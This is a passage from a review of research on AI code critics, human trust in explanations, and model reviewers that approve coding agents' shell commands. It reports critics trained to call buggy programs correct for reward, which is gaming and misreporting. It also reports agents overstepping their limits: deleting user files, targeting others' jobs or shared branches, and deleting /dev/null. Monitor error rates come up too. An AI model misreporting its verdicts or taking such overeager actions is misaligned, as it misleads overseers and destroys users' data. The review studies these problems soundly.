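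Training made StarCoder's explanations more useful to readers. Two developers rated each explanation for 50 wrong programs, on a scale from 1 for completely wrong or misleading to 5 for correct with a detailed hint. StarCoder's average rose from 1.73 to 2.60 after training on examples and to 2.76 after reinforcement learning, which was still below the middle of the scale. GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 3.21.

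Both ways of checking the explanations can let errors through. A model can fix a program after giving the wrong reason for its failure, and the filter then keeps that reason as a good example. The similarity score is higher for typical wording, but changing a single word can make an explanation false. For the list-splitting function, "drops the last item" and "drops the first item" would probably score about the same.

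### Verdicts that match the tests

A yes-or-no verdict is easier to score. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a model to judge a coding agent's work, with a reward of +1 if its verdict matches the test results and −1 if it doesn't. This stage of training needs no written critiques, and 91.3% of the training data had only test results.

Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, studied which parts of such training are worth the resources they take. Their models received two to five programs for a competition problem, exactly one of which passed every test. The reward was 1 for choosing that program, 0 for choosing another, and −1 for an answer in the wrong format. Choosing at random would be right about 32% of the time. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters and removed one part of the training at a time.

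The full procedure gave the best results in most settings, but which parts of it mattered depended on model size. Small models gained most from practising on answers they had just generated, instead of a fixed collection. The largest model needed to reason before answering, especially when the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of the tests. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on a fixed collection came close to the full procedure's results with less than a fifth of the compute. Asking a model several times and combining its answers helped only modestly, and did not make up for leaving out any part of the procedure.

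Training a model to judge code can also help it write code. *Critique-Coder* (2025) mixes rewards for correct programs with rewards for correct verdicts in critiques. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on this mixture scored 59.0 on LiveCodeBench, 2.4 points more than with rewards for programs alone. The model did worse when trained only on critiques than when trained only on programs.

Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, train a writer and a critic together. The critic learns to predict whether a draft passes, to score passing drafts above failing ones, and to name the type of failure. Its scores also affect the writer's training. For a group of drafts for the same problem, the training signal for draft *i* is

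Aᵢ + αρSᵢ,

where Aᵢ comes from the test result, Sᵢ comes from the critic's score, α is a fixed weight, and ρ is the rank correlation between the test results and the critic's scores in that group. If the critic's ranking has nothing to do with the test results, ρ is zero and the writer learns from the tests alone.

On six benchmarks, a writer based on Qwen3-8B averaged 40.1% after training on example programs. Using a trained critic to pick among its drafts raised this to 42.5%, training the writer on test results without a critic raised it to 44.9%, and training both together raised it to 48.3%. On these numbers, someone who has tests for training and can improve only one of the models would gain more by improving the writer. The critic's diagnoses are also limited to labels such as "timeout" or "assertion", which identify the kind of failure but not the line that caused it.

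### Paying for a bug report

A critic can reach a correct verdict for the wrong reason. One remedy is to require it to support every "buggy" verdict with an input that breaks the program. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) shows how easily the size of the reward can undermine this remedy.

Suppose a program has a bug that the tests miss. If the critic answers "correct", it receives a reward of b, because no test contradicts it. If it answers "buggy", it receives a reward of r only if the input it supplies makes the program fail. If that happens with probability p, its average reward for answering "buggy" is pr, and training favours calling the program correct when pr is less than b. Before this training, a code model in the experiment found such an input 73.5% of the time, so if b is 1, r must be at least about 1.36 for training to favour reporting the bug.

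Bottman and Oblomkov trained two small code models on short Python programs, half of which contained one deliberate change that made them fail. To imitate bugs that tests miss, they rewarded the verdict "correct" without running any tests. When pr was 0.95 times b, both models called at least 97% of the buggy programs correct after training.

Raising r too far caused the opposite problem. Before this training, the models called 80% and 74% of the correct programs correct. After training with pr at twice b, they called 79% and 78% correct. With pr at three times b, the figures fell to 45% and 52%, because the models' tendency to answer "buggy" had spread to programs without bugs. They did recognise more of the buggy programs, 93% and 87%.

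The range that works is narrow at the start because "correct" is also the right answer for half of the programs. Early in training, a model can become more honest about buggy programs only if

p̃r/b > 1 + κ,

where p̃ is the success rate on the programs where the model still gives both verdicts, and κ measures how strongly training on the correct programs pushes the model towards answering "correct" everywhere. For both code models, this required pr to be about 2.1 times b, and they began to reject good programs at only slightly higher pay. These are single runs with small models, so the exact limits won't carry over to other critics, but every reward of this form has to balance the same two errors.

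In a related experiment, the models had to say whether a conclusion followed from a list of facts and rules. When the reward favoured the unchecked answer, some models began claiming that almost everything followed. Bottman and Oblomkov then examined the models' activations with a simple classifier fitted before training. It still separated problems where the conclusion followed from those where it didn't, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. The models still had the information needed for the right verdict but had stopped using it in their answers.

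## Experiments with people who read explanations and critiques

In most of the experiments so far, a model acted on the explanation or critique, for example by revising its draft. But a user who asks a model to explain a function has to decide whether to trust the code, and an explanation that helps a model repair its draft may not help the user make that decision.

As the list-splitting example showed, an explanation can expose a wrong assumption, but it can also make wrong code look right. The effect probably depends on how much the reader knows and how easily they can check the explanation.

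### When explanations mislead and when they help

Researchers ran such experiments on other tasks before they turned to code. They call it *overreliance* when a person accepts an AI's wrong answer. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowdworkers check factual claims with either a search engine or a language model that judged each claim and explained why. The crowdworkers relied on the model too much when its explanation was wrong. Si and colleagues warn against replacing the sources with such explanations where a mistake would be serious.

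Most earlier experiments had also failed to show that explanations reduce overreliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit, so an explanation helps if it makes checking easier than solving the task. If checking the explanation is as hard as solving the task, people have little reason to read it closely. In five experiments, people engaged more when checking took less effort or when more was at stake. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a later review of the field by Fok and Weld similarly concludes that explanations help only insofar as they let people verify the answer.

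For the list function, this is a reason to name the failing case rather than give a general description, because checking the description takes about as much work as checking the code itself.

### Comments on right and wrong assertions

The most direct recent test with programmers used assertions, which are lines that stop a program with an error if a stated condition is false. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, a working function, its description and a model-written assertion about its result. Each programmer judged ten assertions, some with a model-written comment describing the assertion. The researchers varied whether the assertion was right and how well the comment matched it.

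Participants correctly judged 73.9% of the right assertions but only 49.0% of the wrong ones. At these rates, if half of all assertions were right, about 59% of the ones participants accepted would be right. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether or not their judgement was correct.

The largest difference was for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. The wrong assertion kept duplicates from the first list, so for [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it required [1, 1] instead of [1]. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

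Comments did not significantly improve accuracy, even when they described the assertion exactly. Participants spent about 115 seconds on an assertion with an exact comment, compared with about 94 seconds on one without a comment.

Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions did the most harm. Participants were right 54.3% of the time with these comments and 62.7% without any comment, though the researchers call this difference anecdotal. Accuracy was significantly lower than with exact comments (p = 0.037), and confidence was significantly higher than with no comment (4.25 vs. 3.99, p = 0.005). Kaufman and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, so the accuracy result is fairly weak evidence. The confidence result is stronger, and more worrying for anyone who asks a model for a quick summary of its code.

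Even a comment that describes a condition exactly may not help much here, because the condition itself may be wrong. The reader still has to compare it with what the function should do, which is the hard part. The result therefore fits the account of Vasconcelos and colleagues, but the experiment did not vary how easy the comments were to check.

Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten other programmers to think aloud while they judged five assertions each, all with exact comments. In 18 of the 29 cases where they considered an assertion wrong, they worked through an input on which it would fail, usually to confirm a suspicion they already had. Of their 50 judgements, 11 were wrong, including 7 of the 12 in which they relied at least partly on intuition. Assertions tended to be easier to judge when participants could compare them with the description piece by piece. For example, one participant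 noticed that an assertion didn't require all the numbers to be integers.

In the main experiment, participants who caught a wrong assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, and those who accepted it spent 97. Reading more carefully may have helped the first group catch the error, but they may also have noticed something odd and spent the extra time confirming it. The functions were short and the assertions came from older GPT models, so the exact rates may not apply to long code changes written by current models.

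### Trust in a review and agreement with it

Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, tested explanations of a review rather than of code. They asked 34 people with programming experience to accept or reject nine real changes to a collection of Python algorithms. GPT-4o had reviewed each change. For three changes, participants saw only its recommendation to accept or reject. For another three, they also saw its comments, and for the last three, they saw the comments plus highlighted code with a detailed explanation of each comment.

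Average trust rose from 3.41 out of 5 with the bare recommendation to 3.77 with comments and 3.99 with detailed explanations. Only the difference between the bare recommendation and detailed explanations was significant. Agreement with GPT-4o was lowest with the bare recommendation and highest, at 89.2%, with comments alone. Time did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations may lead people to question the recommendation more often. That would be useful if people questioned it when it was wrong, but agreement rates can't show whether they did. Participants had to move the mouse over the highlighted code to read the detailed explanations, so some may have trusted the system more without reading them. A fault in the shuffling also paired some sets of changes with some kinds of explanation more often than with others, which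 may have affected the results.

Comments inside the code can also make people more willing to use it. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) had 173 programmers try a JavaScript problem and then showed them an AI solution with or without AI-written comments. The comments affected how closely the participants' final programs resembled the AI's, regardless of their expertise. Kaufman and colleagues cite this as evidence that comments can increase adoption. Adopting more of the AI's code is only good if that code is right, so this experiment also doesn't measure how well people catch faults.

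### Starting from a model's list of faults

A critique directs the reader's attention to possible problems, which should make checking easier. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 29 developers who had an average of 11 years' programming experience. The researchers planted 48 issues in 12 programs of 75 to 528 lines, including logic bugs, duplicated code and misleading documentation. The developers wrote 72 reviews, a third from scratch, a third starting from a review by GPT-4, and a third starting from a review that named every planted issue. The researchers presented this last kind of review as automatically generated.

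| | From scratch | From GPT-4's review | From the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All issues reported per review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported more issues, but not more of the planted ones. GPT-4's reviews included 42% of the planted issues on average, and the developers added few of the others. GPT-4 missed, for example, a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16. On average, the developers kept 7.1 of the 8.8 issues in GPT-4's review. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the extra issues from GPT-4 an average of 1.6 and the planted ones 2.2.

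The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. GPT-4's review could have halved or doubled the odds of finding a planted issue, judging by the standard error in the paper's statistical model. But the smaller number of different lines in the table supports the researchers' explanation that developers concentrated on the places GPT-4 had pointed out. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critiques likewise kept or deleted its comments more often than they added their own. If readers add little to a model's list, the list helps them only when it contains more of the serious faults than they would have found alone.

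Neither kind of supplied review saved time or increased the developers' confidence. Even with the complete review, they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Because every comment in that review was correct, the result doesn't show whether they would have recognized a false alarm.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after the developer has submitted their own comments. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) summarizes earlier research on a similar method, in which people had to engage with a task before they saw the AI's answer. This reduced overreliance but took more effort. A user could do the same by writing down what they expect a function to return before asking the model to explain it.

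### What the reader already knows

A reader who can't follow the code has little to check an explanation against. UC San Diego's *Comprehension of LLM-Generated Code*, a set of course slides, describes a 2025 experiment by Zi and colleagues with beginning programmers. The students read a description of a function and predicted what it should return for three inputs. Then they read a model's code for the function and predicted what the code would return for the same inputs. The second task appeared to be harder than the first, and it was harder when the code had bugs. The experiment shows where beginners need help, but it didn't test whether explanations provide that help, because the students had none to read.

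*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people with limited programming skills used plain-language descriptions to understand and fix AI-written code, especially when the descriptions clarified jargon and showed what the code did as it ran. In its own study, business users judged explanations of data-analysis code, and the researchers encouraged them to distrust the AI and gave them an incentive to do so. This helps to separate people who don't check an explanation, the only group that a warning to be careful can help, from people who check it and still can't tell that it is wrong.

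Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programmers' years of experience or skill in Python predicted their accuracy. However, all the participants could read Python, and the functions needed no special knowledge. Knowing a particular library may matter more, since some of the contractors who competed with CriticGPT missed bugs partly because they didn't know the libraries the code used.

To compare the two variables properly, an experiment would need readers who know a library and readers who don't, with some in each group given a general description and others a specific input to try. It would also need both correct and faulty code, because otherwise an explanation that makes people suspicious of everything would look helpful. None of these experiments did all of this.

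### Follow-up questions while learning a library

Using a model may also affect how much a person knows when they next check code. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly divided 52 programmers into two equal groups and gave both groups two short tasks in Trio, a Python library new to them. One group could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

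The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The difference was significant (p = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin also give it as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes faster, but this was not significant. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, the gap was largest on debugging questions. They think this is because people without AI ran into more errors (a median of three, compared with one) and had to resolve them on their own.

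Shen and Tamkin then watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted most of the participants by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
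| Only had it write the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it debug or verify their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The people who asked follow-up questions about generated code had the highest average quiz score, but there were only two of them. The researchers also did not assign people to the groups in this table. People who are curious or already skilled may ask more questions and also do better on a quiz, whether or not the answers teach them anything. The random assignment shows only that access to the assistant lowered scores, even though 21 of the 25 people with recordings asked for some kind of explanation.

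People who repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or confirm their code, with questions such as "Does that look right?", had the lowest average. Shen and Tamkin think these people relied on the assistant to solve problems instead of clarifying their own understanding. But people who were already struggling may have asked such questions more often.

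## Tests and case reports on checking shell commands before they run

A shell command takes effect as soon as the user presses Enter, whereas a function can be tested before a program calls it. Few people write tests for a command they plan to run once, and files deleted from the command line usually don't go to a recycle bin.

A command's effect depends on the state of the system as well as on the command and its arguments, according to *ShIOEnv* (2025). For example, `rm notes.txt` deletes a file if the current directory contains `notes.txt` and prints an error message if it doesn't. A reviewer that sees only the command's text has to guess which files exist, which directory the user is in and who else uses the machine.

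### The order of terms in a find command

Suppose a user wants to delete all the log files in the current directory and its subdirectories. This command does that:

```
find . -name "*.log" -delete
```

An explanation of each part might read:

- `find` goes through every file and directory below a starting point.
- `.` makes the current directory the starting point.
- `-name "*.log"` tests whether a name ends in ".log". (The quotation marks keep the shell from replacing the pattern with matching file names before `find` starts.)
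- `-delete` deletes the file.

Now suppose that the writer put the last two parts in the other order:

```
find . -delete -name "*.log"
```

This command deletes everything below the current directory, yet the same four explanations apply to it word for word because they leave out how the parts combine. According to *find(1)*, the manual page for GNU `find`, the program evaluates the terms from left to right for each file, with an implied "and" between them, and skips the second term if the first is false. In the first command, `notes.txt` fails the name test, so `find` skips `-delete`. In the second, `find` deletes `notes.txt`, then tests its name and does nothing with the result.

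The manual page warns about putting `-delete` first, but people still make the mistake. In *Docs for find -delete out of sync*, admin4 (2022) complained about a command of this form and bet that 90% of people would expect it to delete only the matching files, though nobody tested that guess. Berny (2022), replying for the project, gave the correct order and explained that `find` had done what the command specified.

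A better follow-up question makes the model apply the rule to specific files: "The directory contains app.log and notes.txt. Which of them will still exist after this command, and why?" To answer correctly, the model has to work out what happens to `notes.txt`, just as a user's question about splitting 10 items into 3 parts made it work out what happens to the leftover item.

Another good question is how to list the files first. The manual page suggests testing with `-print` before adding `-delete`, and FreeBSD, an operating system with its own version of `find`, added similar advice to its manual in December 2023. The new word has to go exactly where `-delete` was:

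```
find . -print -name "*.log"
```

This lists `notes.txt` along with everything else, which exposes the fault. But a model asked for a listing command may write a new one in the usual order, `find . -name "*.log" -print`. That lists only log files, so the user may wrongly conclude that the faulty command is safe.

A correct listing can still differ from what the command deletes. `-delete` makes `find` process a directory's contents before the directory itself, which disables `-prune`, the option for skipping directories. `-depth` has the same effect, so the manual page recommends adding it to the trial run. Even the first command may delete more than the user expects, because an empty directory called `old.log` also matches. Adding `-type f` before `-delete` limits the deletion to ordinary files.

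### How well models judge commands from their text

Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation*, tested whether models can tell when two commands do the same thing. Bash is the usual shell on Linux. The researchers had two different working commands for each of 300 tasks, and they made another 300 pairs by matching commands from different tasks. The model judging each pair saw the task and both commands, with or without the text each command printed when run.

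| Judge | Equivalent pairs recognised: text only | With output | Overall accuracy: text only | With output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 51% | 91% | 76% | 95% |
| GPT-3.5 | 37% | 60% | 69% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 74% | 53% | 82% |
| Text-similarity model | 88% | 83% | 85% | 90% |

The text-similarity model only measures how similar two pieces of text are. It compares the commands in one condition and their output in the other.

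Without seeing the commands' output, GPT-4 almost never accepted a wrong pair, but it rejected half of the right ones. Seeing the output nearly eliminated these false rejections. In one example, two commands report the same disk usage in different units, which a judge that knows the task can easily see from the output.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether GPT-4 would catch the `find` mistake. Commands from different tasks usually look different, and the text-similarity model beat GPT-4 at judging them without running anything. The two `find` commands contain the same words, so a judge that relied on similarity would accept them as equivalent. Westenfelder and colleagues point out that changing a single flag can change the output completely, but they didn't test wrong pairs with such small differences.

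Printed output wouldn't help with the `find` example either, because both commands normally print nothing. A check would have to compare the files before and after the command runs. The earlier benchmark that Westenfelder and colleagues built on does this by running each command in its own container, an isolated copy of a system.

That benchmark also shows how hard it is to check commands by eye. People had selected its 224 tasks and reference commands by hand, but when Westenfelder and colleagues verified them, 67 of the commands did not run or did not do what the task described. When asked to remove empty folders, Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models they tested, wrote a suitable `find` command, then added a second command that deleted `/dev/null`, a special file that Linux programs use to discard output. This corrupted the test container. The researchers recommend that people check every generated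 command and try it in an isolated environment first.

### Describing a command and comparing it with the request

In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reference-less Automatic Code Validation and Refinement*, Vo, Paulovicks and Sheinin (2025) at IBM had models review commands without a correct answer to compare them with. Their evaluator lists what the task requires, describes what the command does, and checks whether the two match in both directions. It also translates the command into simplified code and checks that against the requirements. The model that wrote the command then gets the verdict and feedback, and may revise the command. In a simpler setup, the model only reviews and revises its own answer.

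They scored the final commands by running them on 150 Bash tasks. The table shows the percentage that worked, averaged over three equal sets of tasks.

| Model | First draft | After self-review | After review by the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 77.3 | 81.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.3 | 63.3 | 66.0 |
| Mistral Large | 65.3 | 68.0 | 71.3 |

Review helped all three models on average, unlike in Huang and colleagues' experiments with maths problems. One reason may be that more of the first drafts were wrong, which left more to fix. Checking the command against a list of requirements may also help more than a general request to reconsider.

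The improvement wasn't consistent. On one set of 50 tasks, self-review lowered GPT-4o's score from 86% to 84%, and on two sets Llama did slightly worse with the evaluator than with self-review. Vo and colleagues don't report how many working commands the reviews broke, and they didn't compare reviewing with writing more drafts.

Vo and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the description being right. Westenfelder and colleagues criticised an earlier tool based on the same idea, arguing that turning a command into plain language is as hard as the reverse. The `find` example supports their argument, because a description that ignores the order of the terms would match the request.

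Fixed rules can help with known mistakes. A rule that flags any `find` command where `-delete` isn't the last term would catch this one every time. *CARE* (2026) combines such rules with a model that can overrule a warning if the command turns out to be harmless. It detected 89% of 65 dangerous commands written for Bash and between 85% and 100% when the researchers adapted them to three other shells. These figures cover only dangerous commands, so they don't measure how many harmless ones the system would stop.

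### Faults in the assumed state of the machine

In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta lost files while trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. According to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), he had asked it to move a directory's contents into a new folder. A simplified version of the commands would be:

```
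mkdir ..\new
move a.txt ..\new
move b.txt ..\new
```

The first line is meant to create a folder called `new`, and the others to move files into it. But in Gupta's analysis, the `mkdir` command failed and Gemini did not detect the failure. When the destination of a Windows `move` command doesn't exist, the command renames the file instead. The first file was therefore renamed `new`, and each later file replaced the one before it, leaving only the last.

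This sequence is Gupta's own reconstruction, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* also describes the loss as reported by him. If he is right, the commands were written correctly and would have worked had the folder existed, so a reviewer could have read every line carefully and approved them. Gupta blames the lack of a check that `mkdir` had worked. A user could get the same protection by asking "What has to be true before I run this, and how can I check it?" and then listing the new folder before moving anything.

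Other incidents involved wrong assumptions about what belonged to the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's internal records. One user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's. Another user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on a program's code), and it tried to delete branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only local copies. A reviewer can correctly explain what each of these commands does without knowing whether it has the right target.

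### A second instance that approves an agent's commands

Coding agents such as Claude Code can ask the user before they run a command, but according to Fortune (2026), some programmers let the agent make more decisions on its own, partly to save time. People also stop reading the requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of them. OpenAI and Anthropic now offer a mode in which a model decides instead of the user. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic's version, auto mode, has become the default on every plan.

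*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, which checks actions by its coding agent Codex. Codex normally works in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and its access to the network. When an action would go beyond those limits, a separate agent based on GPT-5.4 decides whether to approve it, considering what the user wants, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

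In auto mode, some actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, don't need a review. A model reviews the rest, including shell commands. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. A quick yes-or-no check comes first, and only the actions it flags get a second check with written reasoning.

Both companies tested their reviewers on *overeager* actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

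| | Auto-review | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 0.9% of sampled actions that users had approved | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions |
| Wrong approvals | 9.7% of artificial overeager actions | 17% of 52 real overeager actions |

The columns aren't a fair comparison of the products, since the actions differ. The 17% is also imprecise, because it represents about 9 of 52 actions, which is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere, auto mode wrongly approved 5.7%.

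Auto mode's two checks show the usual trade-off between missed faults and false alarms. The quick check alone wrongly refused 8.5% of real actions and wrongly approved 6.6% of overeager ones. Adding the second check cut wrong refusals to 0.4% but raised wrong approvals to 17%. In most of the wrong approvals that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

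Wrong approvals and wrong refusals shouldn't count equally, as fixes and regressions do in the break-even rule. If 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, a reviewer with auto mode's error rates would stop about 8 of them, along with about 40 harmless ones. That may be worthwhile, because Anthropic says the agent usually needs just one more attempt after a wrong refusal, while the user can lose their files after a wrong approval. Still, Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems, and Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security.

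besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a separate test that found much higher error rates. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 requests for jobs such as cleaning up branches or restarting a service, and varied how specific and how risky the requests were. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions that went beyond the request (81%) and stopped 22 of 111 acceptable ones (20%). Even among the excessive actions that reached it, the reviewing model let through 70%. A Claude model labelled the actions, with some human checking, and whether an action exceeds a vague request is partly a matter of opinion. The result is still a good reason not to expect the published 17% when instructions are vague.

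### What the reviewer should see

Anthropic also tested what to show its reviewer. Adding the agent's explanations and the results of its commands made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions. Showing only the actions led to the fewest wrong approvals, but the reviewer also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. This is further evidence for showing a reviewer the user's own words but not the agent's reasoning.

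Without the results, though, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up a job's name or made it up, as Anthropic notes. In Gupta's case, such a reviewer would have seen the `mkdir` and `move` commands but no sign that `mkdir` had failed.

Another approach is to run a command, then review its changes before making them permanent. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes judging an agent's commands by their consequences. In its experiments, when the approver blocks a command, the test system undoes it and the agent is told why. In a case like Gupta's, a list of the changed files would show that one file had replaced another. But undoing changes on one machine can't take back data that a command has already sent to another.

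## Records of AI code review in daily use

Teams of programmers usually review code through *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. Other people can comment on individual lines, the author can revise the change, and someone with permission then merges it into the main code or closes it. Many teams now run an AI reviewer on every pull request, and the sites that host the code record the comments, revisions and outcome that follow.

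These records cover real mistakes in large codebases, which most benchmarks lack. But they come without an answer key, so companies and researchers measure how people respond:

- how often a comment leads the author to change the code
- how people react to a comment, for example with a thumbs-up or by marking it as wrong
- how often the team later reverts (undoes) a merged change

The first two give a rough idea of precision, though an author may ignore a real fault or change sound code just to satisfy the reviewer. None of the three gives recall, because the team can't count undiscovered faults. Suppose 100 pull requests contain 40 faults, and a reviewer makes 10 comments, 8 of which each lead an author to fix a different fault. The team can see that authors acted on 80% of the comments, but not that recall is only 20%. Some of the other 32 faults may later cause reverts, but only if someone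 notices them and thinks they are serious enough.

The figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cloudflare are also the companies' own data about tools they built themselves.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, two models for its coding agent Codex. CriticGPT, which OpenAI had designed for simpler tasks, influenced the reviewer's methods.

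Most earlier AI reviewers saw only the changed lines, perhaps with a little surrounding code. If someone changes the list-splitting function to return parts of unequal size, only the rest of the codebase can show whether a later step needs equal groups. OpenAI had people rate reviews of recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole codebase and permission to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. OpenAI added both at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Training for code review improved the results further.

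Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall for higher precision, because they expect developers to bypass a noisy reviewer. In slightly simplified notation, they want each comment to have a high value of

pS − V − (1 − p)F,

where p is the chance that the comment is correct, S is the cost it saves if it is, V is the cost of checking it, and F is the damage done by a false alarm. Suppose a bug would cost an hour to fix later, checking the comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm costs another 5. The comment is then worth making if it has more than about a 23% chance of being right. A comment on style that saves 5 minutes isn't worth making even if it is certainly right, because checking it takes longer.

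For training a model to write code, they prefer the opposite balance, accepting more false alarms because no person has to read them. An automatic check used in training can also draw on extra information about what the task requires, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the developer meant.

The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. The overall figure within OpenAI was 52.7%. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains about as effective on Codex's code as on human code.

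The writer and the reviewer are the same model, so the figures come close to a large-scale record of fresh-instance review. But they are weak evidence about shared blind spots, because a reviewer that misses the kinds of mistakes it makes itself will leave fewer comments, and authors may still act on the same share of them.

A separate test measured something closer to recall. The researchers collected problems that an earlier review model had found and people had confirmed, then had GPT-5.1-Codex look for the same problems under different token limits. Even with a small fraction of the tokens it took to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious problems. A higher limit mostly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence more accurate.

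This is some of the best evidence from daily use that finding faults can take less work than writing code. But it covers only faults that a similar model had already found once, so it leaves out the faults that are hardest for such models to see. The reviewer also found a smaller share of the known problems in Codex's code than in human code, and its results on Codex's code fell faster as the limit shrank. A model may have more trouble finding its own mistakes, or the faults in Codex's code may have been subtler.

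By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, and over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive. The 80% figure leaves out people who ignored a comment, since they left no reaction.

### Anthropic's Code Review

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* introduced a service that runs several agents on each pull request. The agents look for bugs in parallel, check the findings to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. According to the product's documentation page, *Code Review*, the agents analyse the full codebase. A review takes about 20 minutes and usually costs between $15 and $25.

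The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company began using the service internally. An increase is expected after adding a reviewer that comments on everything it finds, and it doesn't measure how many faults the comments prevented. The service reported issues on 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and on 31% of changes of under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5.

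In one case, the AI reviewer flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken the login system of a live service. The engineer fixed it before merging and later said they wouldn't have caught it alone.

Anthropic also reports that engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect, whereas in Song's experiment about seven in ten reports matched no planted error. The extra checking step probably explains part of the difference. But an engineer who finds a comment trivial, or never reads it, has no reason to mark it as incorrect, so the figure is a lower limit on the share of bad findings, and precision may be below 99%.

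### How the Claude Code team reviews its own code

With two co-authors, Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, described the process of the team that builds Claude Code, where Claude writes about 90% of the code. A change goes through these steps:

1. Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh context.
2. On the pull request, several agents look for bugs and others vote on each finding. A separate review covers security. Any open finding blocks the merge.
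3. A classifier sorts the change by risk. Depending on the result, it needs approval from no one, one person or two people.
4. After the merge, Anthropic employees usually try the new version first, and the team can switch off new features if they cause trouble.

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but it doesn't mean that fewer faults reached the main code. If the number had exactly doubled and the share reverted had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more pull requests than before. The team can also deal with a fault by switching off a feature or merging a repair, neither of which counts as a revert. Because the models, the tests and the kinds of change may all have changed over those months, no one can say how much of the drop is due to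 the AI reviewer.

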